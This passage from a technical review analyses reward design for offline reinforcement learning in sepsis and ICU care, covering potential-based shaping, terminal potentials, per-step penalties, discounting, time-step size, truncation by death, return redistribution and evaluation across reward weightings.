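The doses cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the patient is in that state before the first dose. If the potential of the last state is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. The same argument applies at any later step, where each action value Q(s,a) falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all 25 dose combinations. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

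Ng and colleagues also proved that, if the designer knows nothing further about how states follow one another, only a shaping term of this form guarantees an unchanged best policy. A clinical reward with intermediate terms of another form lacks this guarantee, but it may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

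### What has to happen when the record ends

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best if the last state's potential is not zero, because the last state depends on the treatments before it. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the program chooses the wrong one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

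Grześ's result requires the state where a trajectory stops to have a potential of zero, even if the same state has a different potential in the middle of another patient's stay. A designer might remember this for stays that end in death or discharge but miss it for sepsis trajectories that stop at a fixed time, 48 hours after onset, when most patients are still in hospital with a measurable SOFA score. A nonzero final potential leaves an extra term in the return, and discounting with γ = 0.99 only reduces that term to 83% of its undiscounted size after 18 steps.

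The correct final shaping reward can look perverse, because it can be large and positive when a patient dies. Let Φ be minus the SOFA score, with no discounting, and consider two invented patients who both start at 8. The first worsens to 14 and dies. Her shaping rewards are −6 as she worsens and +14 at death, when the potential goes from −14 to 0. The second improves to 2 and survives, with shaping rewards of +6 as he improves and +2 at the end. Both totals are 8, so only the terminal reward distinguishes the two patients, as it should. If a designer finds it absurd to reward a death with 14 points and deletes the last shaping reward, the totals become −6 and +6. The agent is then rewarded for a low last recorded SOFA score as well as for the terminal outcome. Grześ notes that his own earlier proposal to set the final shaping reward to zero fails for this reason.

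### What shaping adds if the best policy stays the same

Shaping can make the best policy easier to find. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. All state values after shaping would then be zero, and a program could learn how good an action is almost immediately, without waiting for the end of the trajectory. Nobody knows those values in advance, but a rough estimate may help.

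For sepsis, a natural choice of potential is the expected terminal reward, calculated from a predicted chance of survival p. If the terminal reward is ±100, this potential is 200p − 100. When the predicted chance rises from 70% to 75% during a window, the potential rises from 40 to 50, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50 − 40 = 9.5. Peng and colleagues used a predicted risk as the whole reward, which made the model's errors part of the objective. If the same prediction is used only for shaping, its errors can slow learning but do not change which policy is best.

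Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values, so it gives the learner a first guess to correct from data. A learner that starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s) and gets no shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and gets them.

In offline learning, the data cannot correct the starting value of an action they don't contain. Suppose a program that keeps its values in a table learns that the recorded doses for a very sick patient are worth about −40, while one dose was never given in that state. Without shaping, the unrecorded dose keeps its starting value of 0 and looks best. A potential of −50 for that state has the same effect as starting the dose at −50, so it looks worst. With a potential of −30, it looks best again. The theorem is about the truly best policy, which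 a program learning from limited records may not find with or without shaping. Shaping can therefore change the policy a real study produces, for better or worse, without contradicting the theorem.

### When the potential difference is the whole reward

Under the theorem, the added rewards leave the goal expressed by the original reward unchanged. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDR* that this is useful only if the original reward already describes ideal behaviour, and they doubt that mortality does. Their system, medR, therefore drops the reward for survival, and its reward is only a potential difference minus a penalty for treatment.

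Without an original reward, the sum above reduces to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), because the terms for all the states in between cancel. A patient who spends two days in severe shock and recovers in the last window therefore gets the same return as one who recovers in the first window and stays well, provided that they start and end in the same states after the same number of steps. The rewards after each dose still help the program learn which doses lead to a good final measurement, but their total does not depend on how the patient got there, so a designer who cares about time spent in shock has to add a separate term for it.

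The rule for the end of the trajectory also has to change. If the designer set the final potential to zero here, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), and there would be nothing to learn. The designer therefore has to keep the final potential and choose its value for patients who have died.

The zero point of the scale now matters if trajectories differ in length. If Φ is minus the SOFA score, γ is 0.99 and a patient's record ends at a score of 10, that ending contributes −9.5 to the return after 5 steps but −8.3 after 18, so a poor ending lowers the return less if it comes later. If Φ is instead 24 minus SOFA, the same ending contributes +13.3 after 5 steps and +11.7 after 18, so delay lowers the return. In true shaping, where the final potential is zero, adding 24 to every other potential would make no difference.

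### Testing the 2017 formula

The three intermediate terms in Raghu and colleagues' reward meet the test to different degrees. The term for a change in SOFA is a potential difference, with Φ equal to −0.125 times the score, except for two departures. It omits γ, which changes the reward by about 0.01 points per step when γ is 0.99 and SOFA is 10. The potential also does not go to zero when the record stops, so if two patients start with the same score, one whose last score is 10 ends up 1 point below one whose last score is 2. Neither departure matters much, because survival and death differ by 30 points.

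The penalty of 0.025 for an unchanged score fails the test, because a patient whose SOFA score stays at 5 incurs it at every step, while a patient whose score alternates between 5 and 6 avoids it. The penalties add up to less than half a point over a whole trajectory.

The lactate term fails by much more. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop of states must add up to zero (Brown University course material, 2024). In the earlier example, where lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one step and returns to 2 over the next four, the lactate rewards add up to +4.09, or +3.94 with γ at 0.99. Raghu and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but it follows from their formula. The term still fails when we account for the time step number in their state, which means that, strictly speaking, no patient returns to an earlier state. A patient whose lactate stays at 2 for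 the same five steps reaches the same final state, but her lactate rewards add up to 0. No potential, even one that varies with time, can give two different totals for the same start and end.

The total depends on the order of events. If lactate rises by 1 in each of four steps and then drops from 6 to 2 in one, the total is −4.09. The formula therefore scores a sudden collapse with a slow recovery 8.2 points higher than a slow decline with a quick recovery. The gain of 4.09 equals the reward for lowering the risk of death by 14 percentage points, because it is 14% of the 30 points between survival and death.

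This flaw in the objective is not evidence that any trained policy exploits it. To do so, a policy would need some doses that reliably raise lactate within four hours and others that lower it gradually, and the network would have to learn these effects from records in which a sharp rise in lactate often precedes death. Raghu and colleagues did not report looking for such behaviour. Their policy, like the doctors, gave vasopressors sparingly to patients with low and medium SOFA scores, but this does not show whether it exploited the flaw.

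A designer can keep the cap without the flaw by applying tanh to the lactate level rather than to its change. With Φ = −2 tanh(lactate/4) and no discounting, for example, the jump from 2 to 6 subtracts 0.89 points, and the four falls together add the same amount back. This also limits the total lactate reward over any stretch of the stay to 2 points, whereas the 2017 formula caps only each step.

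### How a cost per step can favour early death

Some rewards include a penalty for every time window in which the patient is ill. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.1 per SOFA point in each window, or 0.4 for a patient with a score of 4. An early death stops these penalties from accumulating, as it does with the summed risk used by Parbhoo and colleagues, so the reward for survival has to be large enough to outweigh the penalties that an early death avoids.

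Suppose that each of 18 steps costs 0.4 and that the last step of the trajectory brings a terminal reward of +R for survival or −R for death. A patient who dies at step 2 pays the charge twice, and a survivor pays it 18 times. Without discounting, the 16 extra steps cost 6.4 points and the outcomes differ by 2R, so survival scores higher only if R is more than 3.2. With γ at 0.99, the condition is

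0.843R − 6.62 > −0.99R − 0.80

which again gives about 3.2. If the designer rewards survival with R and leaves death at 0, the threshold rises to 6.9.

| Course of illness (cost 0.4 per step, γ = 0.99) | Return with R = 3 | Return with R = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives all 18 steps | −4.09 | +6.02 |
| Dies at step 2 | −3.77 | −15.65 |
| Dies at step 18 | −9.15 | −19.26 |

A terminal reward of 15 makes the return for survival more than 21 points higher than for early death, but the last two rows show that among patients who die, the return is still higher for those who die sooner. This matters because the program chooses between treatments with different chances of survival, and for a very sick patient the realistic alternative to an early death may be a long course of treatment that will probably fail. With R at 15, the long course has the higher expected return only if its chance of survival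 is above 14%. Without the penalty per step, any chance of survival would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to the weights published by Wang and colleagues, under which a patient who stays at a SOFA of 12 loses 1.2 points in each of the 12 windows. A patient who stays alive to the end therefore loses 12 more points than one who dies in the second window, while survival earns 50 points more than death. Without discounting, the longer course has the higher expected reward only if the patient's chance of survival is above 24%. A policy can act on this only if the records contain treatments that lead to earlier deaths, and Wang and colleagues' results don't show that this happened. Some doctors and families might also choose to stop treatment at such odds, but they would do so openly, whereas here the decision follows from a constant that the designers chose for another purpose.

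A bonus for every step has the opposite effect. Under the EZ-Vent reward, a stable patient who stays on the ventilator for 40 steps collects more points for measurements in range than one who comes off it after 10. Potential-based shaping avoids both problems because the shaping reward at the last step cancels what the earlier steps added.

### Organ-failure scores after death

In all these calculations, the designer chooses a number for death, because the measurements stop when the patient dies. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, stress that a SOFA score after death is undefined, not missing. If a laboratory loses a blood sample, the patient still had a creatinine level that a statistician can try to estimate, but a patient who died at hour 30 had no SOFA score at hour 48. Park and colleagues report that this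 affects 15% of the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

Comparing final SOFA scores only among survivors can make a beneficial treatment look harmful, because treatment changes who survives. Suppose 80 of 100 patients survive without a treatment, with an average final score of 4. With the treatment, the same 80 survive with an average of 3.5, and ten more survive but are still very ill, with an average of 14. The average among survivors rises to (80 × 3.5 + 10 × 14) / 90, or about 4.7, even though the treatment saved ten lives and lowered the average score of the other 80.

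When patients drop out of a study, standard statistical methods give more weight to similar patients who stayed. Park and colleagues object that researchers misapply these methods to deaths. This in effect treats patients who died as if they had scores that nobody recorded, and uses survivors' scores in their place.

The combined rewards from sepsis research avoid the undefined score by expressing the value of death in SOFA points. The difference between survival and death equals a change of 240 points in the 2017 formula and 50 points in Wang and colleagues' formula. The SOFA scale only goes up to 24, so both formulas rank death below any degree of organ failure, but this difference is almost five times as large in the 2017 formula.

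Park and colleagues try to do without a price. They consider two decisions, each to treat or not, which makes four possible sequences of treatment. Every patient belongs to one of 16 types, according to which of the four sequences he or she would survive. "Always-survivors" would live under all four. "Protectable" patients would live if treated at least once and die otherwise, "defiers" would die if treated at all and live otherwise, and "never-survivors" would die in any case. Only always-survivors have a final score under every policy, so Park and colleagues define the value of a policy π as the average outcome Y among them:

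V(π) = E[ Y under π | always-survivor ]

Nobody can observe a patient's type, because each patient receives only one of the four sequences. Park and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, meaning that treatment never causes the death of a patient who would have survived without it. Anyone who would survive untreated would then survive any treatment, so a patient's probability of being an always-survivor equals the probability of surviving without treatment, which researchers can estimate from untreated patients. The method predicts each patient's outcome under the policy and averages the predictions, weighting each by the patient's probability of being an always-survivor. It also assumes that always-survivors have, on average, the same outcomes as other survivors with the same measurements.

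In simulations with 2,000 patients per run, 65% to 70% of whom survived, the policies learned this way made the right decision for always-survivors 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a standard method that treats deaths as dropouts. The theoretical objection to the standard method is serious, but it made little difference in this test.

Park and colleagues then applied the method to MIMIC-III, using the last 48 hours of data from patients with a starting SOFA above 8. The treatment was mechanical ventilation during each of two periods, and the outcome was the negative of the final SOFA score. The learned policy tended to ventilate older and heavier patients in the first period and hardly anyone in the second. Over 50 random splits of the data, it came closer to the estimated optimum than the policy from the standard method. But they computed that optimum with their own estimator,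 which gives their method an advantage.

The data were also a weak test of a method for handling death, because 98.9% of the 1,821 patients survived the study period, leaving about 20 deaths. Ordinary missing data were a far larger problem than truncation by death, since 51.6% of patients had no final score for reasons other than death, such as discharge.

Monotonicity is the most questionable assumption, because it rules out defiers and everyone else whom a treatment would kill. Park and colleagues had too few deaths to check it. They defend it on the grounds that doctors regard ventilation as life-saving. Yet they also suggest that their policy avoids late ventilation because of the procedure's risks, and it is hard to believe that these risks never kill a patient. Monotonicity would be even harder to defend for fluids, since too much fluid can fill the lungs. Park and colleagues also tested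 how much their results depend on the other assumption, that always-survivors resemble other survivors, and found changes of at most 12%, but that analysis still assumes monotonicity.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the only decision is whether to ventilate. Of 100 patients, 80 would survive without ventilation. Ventilation would kill five of those 80, save none of the other 20, and lower the final SOFA score of the remaining 75 by one point. The method counts all 80 as always-survivors. If the five are otherwise typical, it estimates that ventilating everyone improves the outcome by one point. Knowing each patient's true type would not help, because the five are not always-survivors and the value excludes them by definition.

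Park and colleagues recognise that a policy for always-survivors does not suit every patient. They suggest applying it only to patients whose estimated probability of being always-survivors exceeds a threshold such as 95%. Alternatively, the designer can subtract from the value a penalty proportional to the mortality expected under the policy. (The printed formula adds this term, but the text calls it a penalty.) The size of the penalty determines how many SOFA points a death is worth, so the designer again has to make the choice that the always-survivor value was meant to avoid.

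## Credit assignment and discounting over long stays

Rewarding only survival removes the need to value a death in SOFA points, but it makes credit assignment harder. Peng and colleagues chose not to train on mortality partly for this reason. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes a model trained only on terminal rewards and lists this difficulty as a limitation of the model.

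### How many patients it takes to compare two doses

Imagine a trial that randomly assigns septic patients to one of two doses in a single four-hour window, where the better dose lowers mortality from 20% to 19%. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.81) / (0.20 − 0.19)²

Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 24,600 patients per group, or 49,200 in total, which is nearly three times the 17,898 patients in the data of Raghu and colleagues.

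The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference in mortality, so smaller differences take far more patients to detect. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900 patients per group, while detecting a fall from 20% to 19.9% takes about 2.5 million. A single dose probably changes mortality by less than one percentage point, since *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* estimated that its policies, followed at every step, could reduce hospital mortality by 1.8–3.6%. With a reward of ±100, one percentage point of mortality changes the expected return by 2 points, while the returns of individual patients have a standard deviation of 80.

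A learning program does not have to meet the standard of a trial, and would need about 2,200 patients per group to pick the better of the two doses four times out of five. Q-learning also removes much of the randomness by using the estimated value of the next state, which averages over many patients who reached similar states. But this only works if the recorded state contains everything that matters, and the program still has to learn the values from the same few thousand deaths.

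There are also few examples of each combination of state and dose. Komorowski's group sorted patients' measurements into 750 states, according to Riachi and colleagues. If all 17,898 patients in Raghu and colleagues' data had all 18 windows recorded, the data would contain about 322,000 windows, or an average of about 17 for each combination of 750 states and 25 doses. Clinicians use some doses far more than others, so many combinations would have fewer.

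Xu and colleagues warn of "superstitious learning", because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. More records would average out this kind of luck. Clinicians do not assign doses at random, however, so more records would not remove the confounding by unrecorded factors that Raghu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Discounting depends on the length of a step

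With γ at 0.99, a terminal reward of 100 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82. How much time those 20 steps cover depends on how the designer divided the record into time steps.

| Time until the reward | Value now, four-hour steps | Value now, one-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 83 | 48 |
| 10 days | 55 | 9 |
| 30 days | 16 | 0.07 |

Riachi and colleagues note that a high discount factor penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones. This holds for records that cover three days in four-hour steps, but not for a month-long stay. To keep the same discounting per hour, a designer who switches from four-hour to one-hour steps has to replace a discount factor of 0.99 with its fourth root, about 0.9975.

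Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Their reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, and they report a discount factor γ of 0.99 for learning, with no adjustment for step length. At the start of an 80-hour record, a final reward of 100 is worth 45 with one-hour steps and 91 with eight-hour steps. The comparison therefore varies both step length and discounting per hour.

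When the reward combines survival with measurements, the step length also changes their relative weight. If a designer applied the formula of Raghu and colleagues to 30-day stays, the 30-point difference between survival and death would be worth 4.9 points on the first day with four-hour steps, but only 0.02 points with one-hour steps. A 0.1 mmol/L fall in lactate would immediately add 0.20 points, ten times the one-hour value.

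Discounting can make even a reward for survival alone favour the wrong treatment if stays differ in length. Suppose that with one treatment 90% of patients survive and the record ends after 20 steps, while with another 95% survive and it ends after 60 steps. With a reward of ±100 and no discounting, the expected returns are 80 and 90. With γ at 0.99 they are 65 and 49, so the program selects the treatment with twice as many deaths. The discount acts as a reward for early discharge, which the designer may not have intended. For patients with less than a 50% chance of survival, the effect reverses, and postponing the end of the record raises the expected return.

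### What it costs to set the discount factor to 1

With γ at 1, a death counts the same whenever it happens, and these distortions disappear. This is possible in intensive care because every stay ends. *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (Ertefaie, 2014) studies diabetes treatment with no fixed end, where γ has to be below 1 to keep the total reward finite. Ertefaie treats γ as part of the research question because it sets how much long-term effects count. The paper proves that its estimates approach the right values as data accumulate if γ is small enough, and for any γ below 1 under an additional assumption.

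Without discounting, errors in value estimates at late steps carry back to early steps at full size. For example, a program that always takes the highest of 25 uncertain values might overestimate by 0.1 points at each step. Over 18 steps, the errors add up to 1.8 points with γ at 1 and 1.7 with γ at 0.99, so the choice of γ hardly matters. Over 720 hourly steps, they add up to 72 points with γ at 1 and 10 with γ at 0.99. Random fluctuations in intermediate rewards also accumulate more when γ is 1. However, discounting doesn't make a single survival reward at a fixed delay easier to learn from, because it shrinks the difference in expected reward between two doses as much as the noise.

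Sun and Tang use γ = 0.99 for learning but γ = 1 for evaluation. Their evaluation therefore estimates the percentage of patients who survive, while the program optimizes a slightly different objective.

### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

A low discount factor can be useful even when the designer cares about the distant future. Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), and *POMRL* (2022) restates it. The theorem covers a program that estimates state transitions from limited data and then plans with a discount factor γ. The designer judges the resulting policy with a higher factor, γ_eval. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 steps for γ = 0.95.

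Planning with the lower factor loses some value because it gives later rewards too little weight. If R is the largest possible reward per step, this loss is at most

R × [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)]

or 80R for the two factors above. But planning further ahead relies more heavily on the estimated model. The theorem's limit on the loss from estimation errors grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations for each state and action. Going from 20 to 100 steps multiplies this limit by 25, and it would take about 625 times as many observations to bring it back down, leaving aside a logarithmic term. These are worst-case limits, and actual losses may be much smaller. In the simulations in *POMRL*, the best γ did rise with the number of observations.

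The argument for a shorter planning horizon helps less when survival is the only reward. With γ at 0.95 and four-hour steps, a reward of 100 that arrives in 30 days is worth 0.01 now, and a neural network's errors would easily hide a value that small. A shorter horizon therefore needs intermediate rewards. As a result, designers with limited data have a reason to use lactate and organ-failure scores, whether or not these are good proxies for survival.

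Intensive-care records also show only part of a patient's condition. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the bounds on both kinds of loss to this situation, but only for a finite number of states. It also suggests discount factors that vary by state. For a septic patient, that could mean planning further ahead in some phases of the illness than in others, though nobody would know beforehand which ones.

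### Credit for the wrong dose

Intermediate rewards shorten the delay between a dose and its reward, but the timing of measurements can link that reward to a different dose. Suppose norepinephrine lowers the invented patient's lactate from 4.1 to 2.9 mmol/L in window eight, but the next blood sample comes in window eleven. If the researchers carry the last value forward, her recorded lactate stays at 4.1 through window ten, and the 2017 formula gives a reward of 1.67 points for the step from window ten to window eleven. If her doctors had already reduced the norepinephrine by window ten, the program would credit the reduction for the fall in lactate. The backward updates pass some of the credit back to the dose in window eight, but also to every dose in between.

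Shorter steps make this worse. If a laboratory measures lactate every six hours, the recorded value stays the same in five out of six one-hour steps.

In medR, Xu and colleagues multiply each measurement's contribution to the potential by a weight that falls with the time since the last sample, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current state. But this weighting can change the reward even when the patient's condition has not changed. If a normal lactate contributes 1 point when it is fresh and 0.5 points after eight hours, the program loses half a point while nobody takes blood and regains it with the next normal result. The dose given just before the new sample then gets a positive reward. The gain and loss nearly cancel over the stay, so the harm is that the wrong doses get credit.

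Organ-failure scores can also lag when they are calculated from the worst values in a 24-hour period, as SOFA usually is. If a researcher recalculates such a score every four hours, a dangerously low blood pressure in window seven raises it at once and keeps it high until window thirteen. Recovery therefore appears a day late and is credited to whatever treatment the patient is receiving by then. *ClinSDT* (2026) rewards each fall from one step to the next in SAPS-II, a severity score also designed to use the worst values in 24 hours. With that definition, its reward would have the same lag.

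Dividing the record into windows can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. Researchers often take the state from the window before the one containing the dose, so that the state includes nothing that happened after the dose. But if a patient's glucose rises at 13:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 13:20, both events fall into the same four-hour window. The insulin then appears to be a response to the earlier, lower glucose, and the rise appears to be its result. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the pairs in which a glucose measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it shared a window. Similarly, in a sepsis record, a fall in blood pressure that prompts a vasopressor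 could look like an effect of the drug.

They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. They trained three algorithms on data with the original decision times and on versions with decisions every ten minutes, two hours or four hours. All the policies trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician that generated the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Off-policy evaluation on the two-hour and four-hour data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved. The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis, because the simulator has fewer measurements and its decision times were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse.

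Sun and Tang also found some advantage for short steps, but their evidence is weaker. On hourly test data, estimated survival was 96.3% for a policy learned with two-hour steps, 93.3% for one learned with eight-hour steps and 94.1% for the clinicians. The two policies' confidence intervals overlap. Each estimate has an effective sample size below 50, from a test set of about 2,750 stays. At the cohort's mortality of 5.9%, about three deaths would be expected among 50 patients. Shorter steps reduce the effective sample further because a policy has more opportunities to differ from the clinicians. The largest effective samples during model selection were about 80 with hourly data and more than 350 with eight-hour data. Sun and Tang also had to evaluate on data divided into windows, a setting in which Frost and colleagues found misleading estimates.

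An alternative is to keep the original decision times. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework in which the time between decisions can vary. If τ is the time to the next decision, the value of the next state is multiplied by γ^τ, so discounting depends on elapsed time instead of the number of steps. Frost and colleagues, who also used this framework, reviewed 50 offline studies in healthcare and found that 43 had converted the data to regular intervals and only one had explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

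### Care after the recorded window

The record stops 48 hours after onset, but patients may later catch new infections, need surgery or have treatment withdrawn. The program's data include none of these events, although the result determines its reward.

A calculation shows how much noise this can add. Suppose that at the end of the 72-hour record, half of the patients have a 10% risk of death and half have a 30% risk. Overall mortality is 20%, and with a reward of ±100, the variance of the return is 6,400. The difference between the two groups accounts for only 400 of that, or about 6%. Even knowing exactly how each dose affects a patient's risk at 72 hours would leave 94% of the variance unexplained. If the risks were 2% and 38%, the unexplained share would still be about 80%.

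Later care that is unrelated to the early doses adds noise, which averages out over enough patients. If the two are connected for reasons the record does not show, later care adds bias. For example, a unit that starts vasopressors early might also be better at taking patients off the ventilator two weeks later, and the program would attribute that benefit to the vasopressors. Some later events are real consequences of the early treatment, such as dialysis after too much fluid, and the reward should include them. A program with data from only the first 72 hours cannot distinguish these consequences from later events that the early treatment did not cause.

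For their survival-only comparison, Xu and colleagues use death before discharge from intensive care instead of death within 90 days. They argue that a program should be judged only on outcomes it can control, and that penalties for deaths 60 days after discharge might train it against stabilising and discharging patients. Their choice shortens the unrecorded period but does not remove it, because many patients stay in intensive care after the record ends. It also changes which deaths count, a question for follow-up studies.

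### Spreading the final reward over the stay

Longer records would include more of the later care, but they put more steps between a dose and the outcome. Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that models trained on short records of fixed length generalise poorly to long stays, where a single final reward is very sparse. They add intermediate rewards based on APACHE II to provide more frequent feedback. To discourage extreme doses, they train with conservative Q-learning, which is designed to underestimate the value of treatments that are rare in the records. They report better performance and more robust safety on MIMIC-III.

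Potential-based shaping is one way to add feedback without changing the best policy. Another is return redistribution, which divides the final reward itself among the steps. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced a well-known version. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) sets out the method, a neural network with a memory reads the trajectory up to each step and predicts the final return. If Ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward is the change in the prediction:

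rₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

Suppose the successive predictions of a patient's return are 40, 50 and 30, and she then survives, for a return of 100. The first reward is the first prediction, and each later reward is the change from the previous value, so the rewards are 40, 10, −20 and 70, which add up to 100. If the last prediction always equals the true return, the rewards in every trajectory add up to its original return, and the ranking of policies stays the same when γ is 1.

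The 70 points remain at the end because redistribution moves credit only to the steps at which the outcome became predictable. If survival depends mostly on care after the record stops, most of the reward will stay at the last step. *RUDDER* reports scores on 52 Atari games, where a program can keep playing and correct a bad prediction, and attributes most of its failures to the prediction network. A network trained on hospital records could link norepinephrine with death, as a risk model can, and the new reward would then penalise starting the drug. For patients who survive, the remaining rewards would offset this penalty, but a program trained on few records might not learn to connect those rewards with the drug.

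The intensive care rewards most similar to this method appear to be those based on predicted risk, such as the one Peng and colleagues used, but they do not add up to the patient's actual outcome.

Xu and colleagues tried a more direct version as a comparison for medR. They gave a language model each patient's whole trajectory and outcome and had it divide +15 points for survival or −15 for death among the steps it rated most important, with 0 for all other steps. In sepsis, the resulting policy chose the same combined dose as the clinicians in 24.8% of survivors' time steps, compared with 25.4% for a policy trained on the undivided survival reward. For dialysis dosing, agreement was 50.6% and 50.8%, respectively. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at credit assignment over time. They suspect that a model given the outcome makes up reasons to rate earlier doses as good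 or bad.

Agreement with clinicians is a doubtful test, because a policy that improved on their treatment would also disagree with them. In off-policy evaluation for sepsis, the redistributed reward scored much better than the undivided one (−17.9 versus −45.3). But another language model wrote the reward function used to calculate those scores, so they do not show which policy would save more patients.

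## Experiments that change only the reward

Every study that compares rewards needs a way to judge the resulting policies, which was also a problem for medR. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) equates the quality of a policy with its expected return. By that definition, each policy should score best under the reward it was trained on, so researchers also have to choose a separate measure to compare the policies.

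### Choosing a yardstick

Suppose a policy trained on survival would save 82 of 100 patients and lower their SOFA scores by 2 points on average, while a policy trained on SOFA would save 80 and lower the scores by 4. If both are evaluated with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, their average returns are 64 and 60, so the survival-trained policy ranks higher. If the reward is the reduction in SOFA score, the returns are 2 and 4, and the SOFA-trained policy ranks higher. If the evaluation adds k points to the survival reward for each point of SOFA reduction, the returns are 64 + 2k and 60 + 4k, so the SOFA-trained policy ranks higher when k is above 2.

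Riachi and colleagues point out that rewarding only survival makes off-policy estimates more variable because the reward is sparse. With an effective sample of 50 patients, slightly more than Sun and Tang had, and a mortality of 20%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, while the two policies in the example differ by only 2. Researchers have therefore tried other measures, such as a range of weightings, a reward from an outside source, or agreement with the clinicians' doses. The choice of measure can determine the result. In the experiments of *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the evaluation set-up materially affected the conclusions about treatment policies.

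Changing only the reward is also difficult. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which learns a reward from discharge summaries, used the same algorithm and settings for every reward it compared. But many offline algorithms add a penalty for doses that are rare in the records, and the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes no difference in plain Q-learning, but with such a penalty it lets the policy move further away from clinical practice. Unless the researchers rescale the rewards, a comparison between ±100 for survival and a few points for SOFA therefore also changes how far the policy can depart from clinical practice.

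### Changing the weights after training

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of this kind in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They used 1,118 admissions of ventilated COVID-19 patients from a database of 25 Dutch intensive care units. The average admission lasted 12.8 days. For each hour, the program chose the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs from collapsing at the end of a breath.

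Roggeveen and colleagues based the intermediate reward mainly on changes in two measures of gas exchange, the P/F ratio and dead space. Dead space is the share of each breath that reaches no working lung tissue, and they estimated it by comparing carbon dioxide in the blood with carbon dioxide in the exhaled air. The terminal reward combined mortality, length of stay in intensive care and where the patient was discharged to. They would have preferred a measure of quality of life to length of stay, but they had too little information about patients after discharge.

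The right weight for gas exchange relative to the terminal reward was unknown, so the researchers trained networks with six different weights, from 0.25 to 8. Combining these weights with variations in the network and its training produced 69,120 models. The researchers derived two policies from each model. One always took the action with the highest value, and the other could change oxygen or PEEP by only one level at a time.

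Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first off-policy evaluation. Roggeveen and colleagues then scored those policies again with the five weights that had not been used to train them, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation. Of the 17,182 policies, 9,635 passed. The other 44% had scored well at first because of the weight used in the first evaluation.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Let D_I be a policy's advantage over the clinicians in the intermediate reward and D_T its advantage in the terminal reward. If the weight w multiplies the intermediate part, the total advantage is

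w · D_I + D_T

This is a straight line in w, so a policy that beats the clinicians at weights of 0.25 and 8 also beats them at every weight in between. But suppose that D_I is 10 and D_T is −2. The advantage is then 0.5 at the lowest weight and 78 at the highest, and the policy passes everywhere although its terminal outcomes are worse than the clinicians'. Only a weight below 0.2 would expose it. (The estimator in the study mixes recorded returns with a model's predictions, so its results need not lie exactly on a line.)

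The procedure also applies the different rewards to the same test data, which contained about 335 admissions. If a policy scores well because importance sampling gives a large weight to a few lucky recoveries, those patients probably also had improving gas exchange and short stays, so the policy will score well under all six reward weights. With 138,240 candidates, some probably benefited from this kind of luck.

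Roggeveen and colleagues say their method requires each part of the reward to be desirable on its own. A shorter stay is not clearly desirable on its own, since a patient who dies on day 3 has a shorter stay than one who recovers by day 20. The mortality term corrects for this if its weight is large enough, but the six weightings vary only the balance between the intermediate and terminal parts, not the balance between death and a long stay.

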